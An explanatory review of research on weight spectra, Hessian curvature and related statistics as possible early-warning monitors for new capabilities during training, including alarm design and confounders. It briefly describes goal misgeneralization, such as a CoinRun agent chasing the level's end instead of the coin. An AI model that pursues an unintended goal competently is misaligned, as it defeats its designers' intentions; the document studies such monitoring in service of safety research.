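# Weight Spectra and Loss Curvature as Early Signals of New Capabilities in Training

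## What would count as an early signal

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, most of which sit in rectangular tables (matrices). Training sets the weights. In each gradient step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The program then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run takes thousands or millions of these steps, and engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

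Anyone with a checkpoint can compute statistics from it without giving the model any test questions. Some describe the weight matrices, such as how many independent directions a matrix effectively uses. Others describe the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends upward around the current weights. Some researchers hope that these statistics shift before a model gains a new skill or starts to generalize wrongly. If so, they could serve as low-compute safety monitors during training.

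### Smooth loss, sudden skills

The loss of a large language model usually falls in a smooth curve, even if the model acquires a skill suddenly, because the curve is an average over an enormous number of predictions. Suppose a skill matters for one prediction in 10,000, and the loss on those predictions drops from 5 to 0.5 when the model acquires it. The average falls by 0.00045, which is too small to notice on a plot.

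Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internals of neural networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe a theory that a model learns many separate units of ability, each perhaps abruptly, but its overall loss still falls smoothly because the data calls for some units more often than others. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for these hidden abrupt changes by grouping examples whose losses changed together. They found interpretable breakthroughs in both synthetic arithmetic and English text.

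The best-known case in language models is the formation of induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by looking back to its first occurrence. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of training. The researchers subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th to measure how much the model gains from the extra context. This difference changed abruptly during the same period of training, and the overall loss showed a small bump.

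### Grokking

The clearest example of a late, sudden change comes from much smaller networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer (the architecture behind language models) with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on half of the equations and held back the rest.

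The network memorized the half of the table it was trained on, reaching near-perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the held-back half until about step 100,000, and accuracy there came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this grokking, meaning generalization long after a model has fitted its training data.

The delay depends heavily on the setup. On a different table, near the smallest workable amount of data, removing one percent of the training data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 percent. With plentiful data, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together. Weight decay, a constant pull of the weights towards zero, helped generalization more than the other adjustments the researchers compared. On some tables, the network never generalized within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo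 97, it failed even when trained on 95 percent of the equations.

Grokking is close to ideal for testing an early signal. The runs take little compute, the step at which the model generalizes can be identified, and researchers can set up runs in which it never does. There is also reason to expect a signal before that step. Nanda and colleagues examined networks that had grokked modular addition and found, as Barez and colleagues recount, that the mechanism for the general solution had grown gradually during the long plateau in test accuracy. But grokking can't settle whether the same measurements would work on a large language model, which differs in its amount of data, its weight decay and the number of passes it makes over the text, and nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings carry over.

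### Phase transitions, and the quarrel over emergence

Researchers often call such events phase transitions. The term has an exact definition in physics, where some transitions show early signs, such as slower recovery from small disturbances. Researchers who study training use it far more loosely. Barez and colleagues use it for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous or that behaviour and structure change together.

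Researchers have disputed whether the jumps are real since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3, for example, scored near zero on three-digit addition across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring creates the jump. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, its score is about p⁵. As p climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 3 percent to 59 percent, with most of the rise at the end. Over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on the benchmark collection the paper examined appeared under two all-or-nothing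 metrics. Wei and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that scoring explains the jumps, but thought it at best an incomplete explanation. The counter-evidence came from continuous metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models and found that on four exam and maths benchmarks the models stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The turn remained on the two benchmarks where they also tried continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models differing only in their random seed fall into separate clusters, again under a continuous score. As of late 2026, metric choice explains some reported jumps but not others, and Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which of the others reflect a real change in a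 model's internal mechanisms.

The debate was mostly about models of different sizes, but it also matters for monitoring a single run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism in its simplest form, where a hidden score grows as a·log(s) + b and the benchmark reports success once that score passes a threshold τ. If s is the training step, the apparent jump occurs at s = exp((τ − b)/a). Raising τ delays the jump, so a strict enough metric can make any statistic that changed at a fixed step look like an early warning, even though the statistic itself is no more informative.

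### Learning the wrong thing competently

Misgeneralization is worth catching as well as new skills. Here, the term means competent behaviour outside the training data that pursues something other than what the designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which the reward came from reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

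*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applies the term only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. In its example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated penalties. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability.

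Misgeneralization makes a harder target than grokking. In grokking, the held-back equations reveal the change as soon as it comes. In CoinRun, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the end of the level earn the same reward on every training level, so no curve of training reward can separate them. Langosco and colleagues saw the difference because they thought to move the coin. (Placing it at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved matters, but that too requires someone to have spotted the ambiguity.)

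The limits of testing are much of the case for looking inside the model. Tests at the end of training come after the money is spent and the behaviour is established. Tests during training help only partly, because a capability can appear so quickly that it is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next. Whoever writes a test must also have some idea of what to look for. A statistic of the weights can be computed without any such idea, but a change in it doesn't show what the model has learned.

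### What an alarm must do

Turning a statistic into an alarm requires a rule fixed in advance. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, raise an alarm when a statistic exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows of training. One also needs to define the onset, the step at which the behaviour first passes a stated threshold, and papers set different thresholds. Wang and colleagues date grokking from 99 percent test accuracy. *ILDR* (2026) uses 95 percent, and *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98 percent in three consecutive evaluations, because accuracy can cross a threshold and fall back. To catch a skill when it first appears, Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, uses 10 percent accuracy held for five checkpoints, on tasks where guessing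 scores below 1 percent. Raising that threshold to 50 percent moved the onset of hard tasks by less than 15 percent, which could still be several thousand steps for a skill that arrives at step 44,500.

Lead time is the onset minus the step of the alarm. The eight runs below are invented.

| Run | Onset (step) | Alarm (step) | Lead time (steps) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | true positive |
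| B | 12,000 | 11,500 | 500 | true positive |
| C | 9,000 | 9,400 | −400 | too late: missed |
| D | 15,000 | none | – | missed |
| E | never | 6,000 | – | false positive |
| F, G, H | never | none | – | correctly silent |

The event occurred in four of the eight runs, a base rate of 50 percent. The alarm came in time for two of those four, a true positive rate of 50 percent. It also went off in one of the four runs without the event, a false positive rate of 25 percent. The median lead among the true positives is 1,750 steps, which looks good partly because it leaves out C and D, where the alarm did not come in time.

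How often a warning is right depends heavily on the base rate. If the event occurs in only 10 runs out of 1,000, the same alarm gives 5 true warnings and about 248 false ones, so roughly one warning in fifty is right. Dangerous events are presumably rare, and a laboratory that halted training at each warning would soon start ignoring the warnings.

The columns also depend on each other. An alarm that fires at step 1 of every run has a perfect true positive rate and the longest possible lead time, but it is useless. Wang and colleagues therefore insist on reading lead time together with the false positive rate.

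A run in which a capability never appears may simply have been stopped too early. If Power and colleagues had stopped their division run at step 10,000, it would have been recorded as a run that did not generalize. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of run: those that ran out of time, where an alarm may well be correct, those that settled into the wrong structure, and those built so that the skill cannot form.

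### At, before, only

Papers on early signals tend to conflate three claims: that a statistic changes *at* a transition, that it changes *before* one, and that it changes *only* when one is coming.

The easiest evidence to get is that a statistic changes at the same time as a capability appears. This requires only one run with saved checkpoints, in which the curves for the statistic and the capability bend in the same place. The match can be scientifically interesting because it suggests that the statistic tracks something real, but as a warning it is no better than testing the model.

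Showing that a signal comes before a capability requires defining the capability's onset in advance and saving checkpoints closer together than the lead one hopes to measure. A strong correlation between the signal and the onset doesn't show that the signal is early. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and compared two ways of predicting when each would learn to continue repeated sequences. One used the training loss, with the most favourable threshold chosen for it, and the other used an attention component that the skill is built on. Both ranked the runs equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but the component gave a median of 975 steps' notice while the loss gave only 50, effectively detecting the skill as it emerged.

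Testing whether a signal moves only before a new capability appears requires runs in which none appears, and many studies have few or none of these. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a measure of how far a small network's first-layer weights concentrate on a few frequencies moved before grokking in 15 of 15 runs, but it also moved in 5 of 5 runs on random labels, which offer nothing to generalize. In nearly every grokking run, the measure triggered the detection rule at about the earliest point the rule allowed, so the length of the baseline period determined the lead time. Effective rank, the number of directions a weight matrix uses, mostly changed after grokking in the same networks.

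It also matters when the researcher picks the statistic. Barez and colleagues observe that in nearly all the demonstrations so far, someone studied the finished model, found a quantity connected with the new behaviour, and traced it back through the saved checkpoints. A quantity chosen that way may have moved before the behaviour appeared in those runs, but measuring how often it moves without a new behaviour following requires new runs, with the rule for what counts as a signal fixed before they start.

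## How the statistics of weights and curvature are computed

Computing weight statistics requires only the checkpoint file. Curvature is a property of the loss, so computing its statistics also requires examples on which to evaluate the loss, and a fair amount of extra computation.

### Singular values and the random baseline

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. Every matrix has a set of mutually perpendicular input directions that it sends to mutually perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each by some factor. These factors are its singular values, and together they form the weight spectrum. A 512 × 100 matrix has 100 of them. If one is close to zero, the matrix nearly removes any input along that direction. Many papers instead use the squares of the singular values, which are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, so a singular value of 3 becomes an eigenvalue of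 9.

Before training, engineers usually fill W with independent random numbers, and random matrix theory describes the resulting spectrum. Suppose W has N rows and M columns, with N ≥ M, and its entries have mean zero and variance σ². For large matrices, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N then lie between σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))², and their histogram follows the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. With σ² = 1, the eigenvalues run from 0 to 4 for a square matrix and from 0.25 to 2.25 for a matrix with four times as many rows as columns. Apart from small fluctuations at the edges, no eigenvalues fall outside the range, so random initialization can't explain an eigenvalue of 30.

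The open-source tool WeightWatcher compares each layer of a network with this baseline, without using training or test data. Prakash and Martin, the tool's creator, describe its two main measurements in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026). These are the tail exponent α and the number of what they call correlation traps. To find traps, the tool shuffles the entries of W, which destroys any pattern across rows and columns, and fits a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the result. A trap is an eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix far beyond the fitted upper edge. Shuffling moves the entries without changing their values, so a trap must come from the values themselves. Either a few are far larger in magnitude than the rest, or their average is well away from zero.

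### The tail exponent

In a trained network, the histogram of eigenvalues usually has a long tail with no sharp upper edge. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization models this tail as a power law, with the density of eigenvalues proportional to λ^(−α) between a lower cut-off λ_min and an upper cut-off λ_max. Doubling λ divides the density by 4 if α is 2 and by 32 if α is 5, so a smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues.

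Under the theory, each range of α describes a different state of the layer. Above about 5 or 6, the layer is still close to random and has picked up little structure. Between 2 and about 5 or 6, correlations have built up and layers typically generalize better. A value of 2 is ideal, and anything below it indicates overfitting. Prakash and Martin treat the limit at 2 as hard and the upper one as loose. These interpretations come from the theory, and whether α actually predicts quality has to be tested empirically.

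Estimating α is harder than the clean ranges suggest. A common method, the Hill estimator, takes the k largest eigenvalues and computes

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ_cut),

where the sum runs over those k eigenvalues and λ_cut is the next one down. Take a toy spectrum of 8, 4, 2 and 1. With k = 1, the formula gives 2.44. With k = 2 it gives 1.96, and with k = 3 it gives 1.72. So the same four numbers describe a healthy layer, a nearly ideal one or an overfitted one, depending on where the tail is taken to begin.

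Real matrices have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, so the estimate varies less, but it still requires a cut-off. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice of k as a trade-off between bias and variance, and uses half the eigenvalues. WeightWatcher picks the cut-off that minimizes the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. Prakash and Martin warn that the result is very sensitive to this choice, and that too high a cut-off inflates α.

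Even with the right cut-off, the estimate of α has sampling error. For independent draws from a power law, the standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√k, which is only a guide here because eigenvalues aren't independent draws. Telling 1.9 from 2.1 with any confidence would take several hundred eigenvalues in the tail, and a grokking network with matrices 128 wide doesn't have that many. Prakash and Martin also found it very hard to fit the tail reliably in one such network, a small transformer trained on modular addition, whose whole spectrum looked like a power law.

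The fitted α also depends on the shape of the matrix. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, point out that the Marchenko–Pastur range narrows as a matrix becomes less square, so an elongated matrix has a more concentrated spectrum and a larger fitted α regardless of how well it is trained. In their example, the 512 × 100 final layer of an image classifier can appear poorly trained under the usual fit when it isn't. To correct for this, they slide a window of fixed proportions over every matrix, pool the eigenvalues of the resulting submatrices, and fit α to the pool.

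They tested the correction on pruning, deleting more weights from layers whose α indicated that they were less well trained. With 80 percent of the weights removed from the language model LLaMA-7B, the correction lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 96.0 to 79.4. Both scores are very poor for a language model, but the gap suggests that the uncorrected α was a less accurate measure of how well layers were trained. The bias is probably less serious when monitoring a single run, because a matrix keeps its shape throughout training. It matters when one averages α over layers of different shapes and compares the average with 2.

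### Several answers to "how many directions?"

The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. In trained networks, singular values are almost never exactly zero, so this count is uninformative and researchers use softer ones. The table applies the common ones to a matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1. It also includes the condition number, which often appears with them although it is not a count.

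| Statistic | Formula | Value for 3, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 3.46 |
| Effective rank, squared form | the same, with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² | 2.31 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.71 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ_max² | 1.33 |
| Condition number | σ_max / σ_min | 3 |

For the first row, the singular values sum to 6, so their shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The entropy of these shares is 1.24, and its exponential is 3.46. Squaring the singular values first gives 9, 1, 1 and 1, with shares of 3/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12. The largest value now dominates, so the result falls to 2.31. All four rank measures equal 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and 4 when all four are equal. They differ in how much the small singular values contribute.

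"Effective rank" is therefore ambiguous without a formula. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, uses the squared form and notes that Roy and Vetterli's original 2007 definition normalizes the singular values directly. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses the term for a third quantity, the smallest number of singular values that hold 99 percent of the spectral energy, which would be 4 in the example. Here the term means the quantity in the first row of the table unless otherwise noted.

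The gaps between these measures grow with realistic spectra. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 100 and 400 of size 1. Its effective rank is about 199, but the squared form gives 1.5 and the stable rank is 1.04. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, reject stable rank because it can stay near one while many directions are active. In support of effective rank, they show that in a language model trained to have concentrated spectra, they could cut each matrix down to its effective rank without hurting the model, while cutting further degraded it sharply. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) reports a pattern similar to the toy example in 3-billion-parameter models, where the output matrix has a stable rank of only about 15 to 20 because the top singular values are much larger than the rest.

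The participation ratio comes from physics and neuroscience. Papers such as *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) apply it to activations (the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output) as well as to weights. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike language models' answers are, computes both the participation ratio and effective rank. It notes that the two often agree qualitatively but can differ in size when the tail is heavy, because effective rank uses entropy, which is more sensitive to the tail. Trained weight matrices have heavy tails, so the two measures can differ in size for them.

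Truong's modular-addition runs suggest that the choice of statistic matters for an alarm. The embedding matrix, which holds the network's representation of each input symbol, was less concentrated when the network began to generalize than after long further training. At that moment, effective rank in its squared form was 2.5 to 2.6 times its final value, the participation ratio was 2.2 times, and stable rank was 1.4 to 1.7 times. All three statistics then fell, but an alarm set to go off when the statistic halves would eventually go off for the first two and never for stable rank.

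Unlike the other statistics, the condition number depends only on the largest and smallest singular values. For a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the Marchenko–Pastur range implies a condition number of about 3. For a square random matrix, the lower edge of the range is zero, so the condition number is large from the start, and one tiny singular value can change it drastically. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* tracked the attention matrices of a 12-layer transformer for 30,000 steps. In some layers, the condition number of the query matrix spiked to between 100,000 and 1,000,000 during the first 10,000 steps, then settled at low values by step 15,000. Such a spike may mean only that one singular value briefly came close to zero, which barely affects the matrix's output.

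The same formulas work on activations, where effective rank is called RankMe, but computing it requires running the model on data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies the entropy formula to the weights, the gradients and the covariance matrix of a layer's outputs. A covariance matrix already contains squares, so the covariance version corresponds to the squared form in the table and isn't directly comparable to the weight version.

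A transformer has dozens or hundreds of weight matrices, so a monitor has to combine their statistics. Andriianov and colleagues take a mean weighted by each matrix's smaller dimension and leave out the embeddings and the output matrix. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* sums over the four matrices in a layer and reports results for one early and one late layer. An average over the whole network could easily hide a change confined to one matrix. If a new skill forms in a few attention components, one would expect the change to be in those components.

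Multiplying W by a constant doesn't change α, any version of rank or the condition number. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same factor, so it can't change these statistics by itself. They change because the gradient steps rebuild some directions and not others. Other regularizers can change them directly. Andriianov and colleagues subtracted a constant from each singular value, which cut the mean effective rank of a 257-million-parameter language model by a factor of 2.17, while its validation loss rose by only 1.1 percent. A large fall in effective rank therefore doesn't necessarily signal a new skill, and values from runs with different regularization aren't comparable.

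### Curvature without writing out the Hessian

If the weights θ change by a small amount Δ, the loss becomes approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient (the slope in every direction) and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvectors of H are the directions in which the loss bends without twisting, and the eigenvalues measure how strongly it bends. A positive eigenvalue means that the surface curves upward along that direction, a negative one that it curves downward. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue.

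The trouble is size. Even the 400,000-weight transformer of Power and colleagues has a Hessian with 160 billion entries. For a model with 7 billion weights, the number is 4.9 × 10¹⁹. Nobody computes such a matrix. What one can compute is its product with a chosen direction v, because Hv is simply the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

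Two gradient evaluations, which every training program can already do, are enough to estimate the product of the Hessian and a vector v. For the loss 3x² + y², the gradient is (6x, 2y). The gradients at x + ε and x − ε differ by (12ε, 0), and dividing by 2ε gives (6, 0), the first column of the Hessian. Automatic differentiation can also compute the product exactly, by differentiating g·v, the dot product of the gradient and v. However, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that fast attention code such as Flash Attention typically has no second derivatives, so this exact method can't be used in many modern training set-ups.

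Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by H. In the example, the diagonal direction (1, 1) becomes (6, 2), then (36, 4), then (216, 8), turning towards the x axis, where the curvature is greatest. The curvature along the current direction rises from 4 to 5.6 to 5.95, approaching the largest eigenvalue, 6. Convergence is quick here because 6 is three times the next eigenvalue. If the top two are nearly equal, it can take hundreds of products.

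The Lanczos method extracts more information from the same Hessian-vector products. At each step, it multiplies the current direction by H and subtracts the components along the two previous directions, which leaves a new perpendicular direction. After m steps, the coefficients form a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H. If the starting direction is random, this matrix also gives a weight for each of its m eigenvalues, roughly the share of all eigenvalues of H near it. Together, the values and weights form a spectral density, a coarse histogram of the whole Hessian's eigenvalues. Its m bars reproduce certain averages of the true spectrum but do not list the individual eigenvalues.

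In exact arithmetic, all the directions would be perpendicular, but rounding errors make them drift, and the method starts to find the same eigenvalue again. These duplicates are called ghosts. Storing every earlier direction and correcting for the drift prevents them, but this takes a lot of memory because each direction has as many entries as the model has parameters. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, saw several ghosts within 25 uncorrected steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps, often 10 for very large models.

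Sometimes the average curvature is enough. It equals the trace of the Hessian H, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, divided by the number of weights. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) estimates the trace with Hutchinson's method, which fills a vector v with random +1s and −1s and averages vᵀHv over many draws. For example, if a 2 × 2 Hessian has 6 and 2 on the diagonal and c in the other two places, vᵀHv is 8 + 2c for v = (1, 1) and 8 − 2c for v = (1, −1). The c terms cancel, so the average is 8, which is the trace.

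An even simpler estimate of the trace needs no second derivatives. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples the next token from the model's predictions, computes the gradient as if that token were the right answer, and squares the gradient's length. On average this equals the trace if the model's predictions match the data. The method suits a model at the end of fine-tuning, which is how the paper uses it. It is less suited to early warning, which is mainly concerned with models that haven't yet learned part of their data.

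### Hessian spectra of very large models

Until 2025, published Hessian spectra covered only models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Granziol then estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one machine with eight GPUs, using at most ten Lanczos steps. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) did the same for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. Large models are split across many GPUs, and the exact method for Hessian-vector products does not work with the usual way of splitting them. Granziol and Juarev therefore used the difference formula, which each GPU can apply to its own share of the weights. Each product takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradients. On a 32-billion-parameter model, one product took 22 seconds on eight GPUs.

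The estimate for the 120-billion-parameter model mainly shows that the computation is feasible at that size. It comes from ten Lanczos steps, without correction for drift, on Wikipedia text cut into 64-token sequences, far shorter than the passages such models normally handle. It contains large negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss on this text curves steeply downward. Granziol and Juarev take this as a sign that the model has not memorized the text, but they don't know what OpenAI trained it on, and they call the plot "only indicative".

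Results on smaller models support their caution. Granziol computed the Hessian spectrum of Pythia 12B on its public training data and found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared when the sample was larger. On Wikipedia text, a larger sample made all the eigenvalues smaller, but large negative ones remained. The Hessian therefore depends on the dataset as well as the checkpoint, so a monitor has to hold the dataset fixed, or a change of data will look like a change in the model.

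The result also depends on the step length ε. If ε is too large, the difference formula averages over a region in which the curvature changes. If it is too small, the two gradients are almost identical and rounding error obscures their difference. On Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev found clear outlying eigenvalues for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and at 0.01 the outliers merged into something resembling the spectrum of a random matrix. They saw a consistent spectrum over the same range for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, though a good setting for a finished model might not suit its early checkpoints.

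Many optimization and compression methods save work by treating each layer separately, ignoring the curvature that links different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this approximation by comparing the full product Hv with the version that omits those links, using random directions v. On a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the average error was 94 percent of the size of the true product. On a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model during fine-tuning, it was 121 percent, and the approximate and true vectors pointed in essentially unrelated directions. The test doesn't measure the error in the top eigenvalue specifically, but it shows that layer-by-layer curvature is a poor approximation of the full curvature.

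### Cheaper curvature during training

A monitor needs curvature at many points in a run, and two methods from 2026 make this affordable for models with billions of parameters.

Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, speed up power iteration by starting from the previous training step's estimate. They computed the exact top eigenvector of a small transformer at every step and found that it usually turned by less than 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, between steps. Five products starting from the previous estimate gave a more accurate result than 20 or more from a random start. They used the method to track models of up to 3 billion parameters. The speedup depends on how far the weights have moved since the last estimate, so the method suits a run in progress and would help less with checkpoints saved thousands of steps apart.

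Kalra and colleagues estimate curvature without Hessian-vector products. They take the direction of the optimizer's next update and find the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which a step in that direction would increase the loss on the batch. They define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. A search that doubles or halves the learning rate and then narrows the interval finds η_c in five or six forward passes, with no gradients beyond the one that training already computes.

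The 2 comes from a classical result that gradient descent on a bowl-shaped surface overshoots by more at each step if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. During neural network training, sharpness tends to rise to roughly 2 divided by the learning rate and then hover there, a state called the edge of stability. For Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update, sharpness is measured on a correspondingly rescaled Hessian, and the limit at the usual momentum setting is about 38 divided by the learning rate.

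Critical sharpness is, to a good approximation, an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. In this approximation, it can't exceed sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, and equals it only if the gradient points entirely along the sharpest direction. The two measures can rise at different times. When Kalra and colleagues trained a small image classifier on its full dataset at every step, sharpness climbed gradually, while critical sharpness stayed nearly flat at first and then rose abruptly. Someone looking for an early signal would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two curves. With smaller batches, both rose gradually.

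Kalra and colleagues also computed critical sharpness on public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Critical sharpness fell quickly early in training, then rose until the end. They had expected the rise, because the limit rises as the learning rate falls. Most language-model runs lower the learning rate over time, so sharpness will drift upward whether or not the model is about to acquire a skill, which is a serious confounder for a safety monitor.

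Unlike the spectral statistics, sharpness also depends on the size of the weights. If a normalization layer cancels the scale of a weight matrix, halving that matrix does not change the model's output but quadruples the curvature with respect to the matrix's entries. Weight decay can therefore raise the measured sharpness without changing the model's behaviour.

### The commutator defect

The commutator defect is a curvature measure that several grokking studies use. Start from weights θ, pick two batches of training data, A and B, and take one gradient step on each. Going first A then B leads to weights θ_AB, and the reverse order leads to θ_BA. The defect is the distance between the two end points, scaled by the sizes of the steps:

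D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖).

The end points differ only if the first step changes the gradient for the second, and the Hessian describes exactly this change. After a step on A, the gradient on B is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on batch B. Working through both orders and subtracting leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

So D reflects curvature even though the program computes only gradients. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* uses four forward and backward passes for each measurement and takes the median over five pairs of batches. It dates the onset of the defect to the first measurement that is above 20 and also more than ten times the run's initial level.

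D measures curvature together with disagreement between batches, although the paper describes it as a proxy for how curved the loss is. D is zero if the loss is flat enough for the gradients to stay constant, but it can also be zero on a strongly curved surface, for instance if the two batches have the same gradient and the same Hessian.

The scaling can also raise D when gradients shrink. Each term in the numerator contains one gradient, while the denominator contains the product of two, so D doubles if both gradients halve and the Hessians stay the same. In grokking, gradients typically become small once a network has memorized its training data, so D could then rise without any increase in curvature. Reporting the gradient norms and the unscaled distance alongside D would distinguish this effect from a rise in curvature.

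### The local learning coefficient

The Hessian approximates the loss as a bowl, which fails if the loss is completely flat in some directions or rises much more slowly than a bowl would. Neural networks have many such directions. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, was designed for them. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the LLC using the volume of the region of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC.

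For the loss w², the region is an interval whose length is proportional to ε^(1/2), so this direction contributes 1/2. For w⁴, the length is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the direction contributes 1/4. A direction that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. The loss w₁² + w₂² + w₃² therefore has an LLC of 3/2, and w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. Multiplying any term by a positive constant doesn't change the LLC, so the LLC measures something like the number of parameters in use, not the steepness of the valley. The LLC can also differ between losses with the same Hessian. At the origin, the Hessians of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ are both zero, but the LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

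Nobody can measure the volume directly in millions of dimensions, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from the checkpoint's weights w*, a program takes many small steps, each combining a gradient step on a batch of data, a pull back towards w* and some random noise. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at w*),

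where n is the number of data points and β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the loss counts against the noise. If many directions are flat, the noise can push the weights a long way without raising the loss, and the estimate is low.

In a single direction with loss ½hw², the curvature h cancels out of the LLC estimate unless the samples are pulled towards w*. Without the pull, a larger h keeps the samples closer to the centre by just enough that the average loss is 1/(2nβ) whatever h is, so the direction contributes exactly 1/2. With a pull of strength γ, its contribution becomes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ). Hoogland and colleagues used γ = 100 and nβ of about 22 for their two-layer language model. At those settings, even with an ideal sampler, a direction with curvature 4.6 would contribute half of what it should, and much flatter directions would contribute almost nothing. In practice,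 the estimate therefore depends on curvature, and LLC values from different settings aren't comparable.

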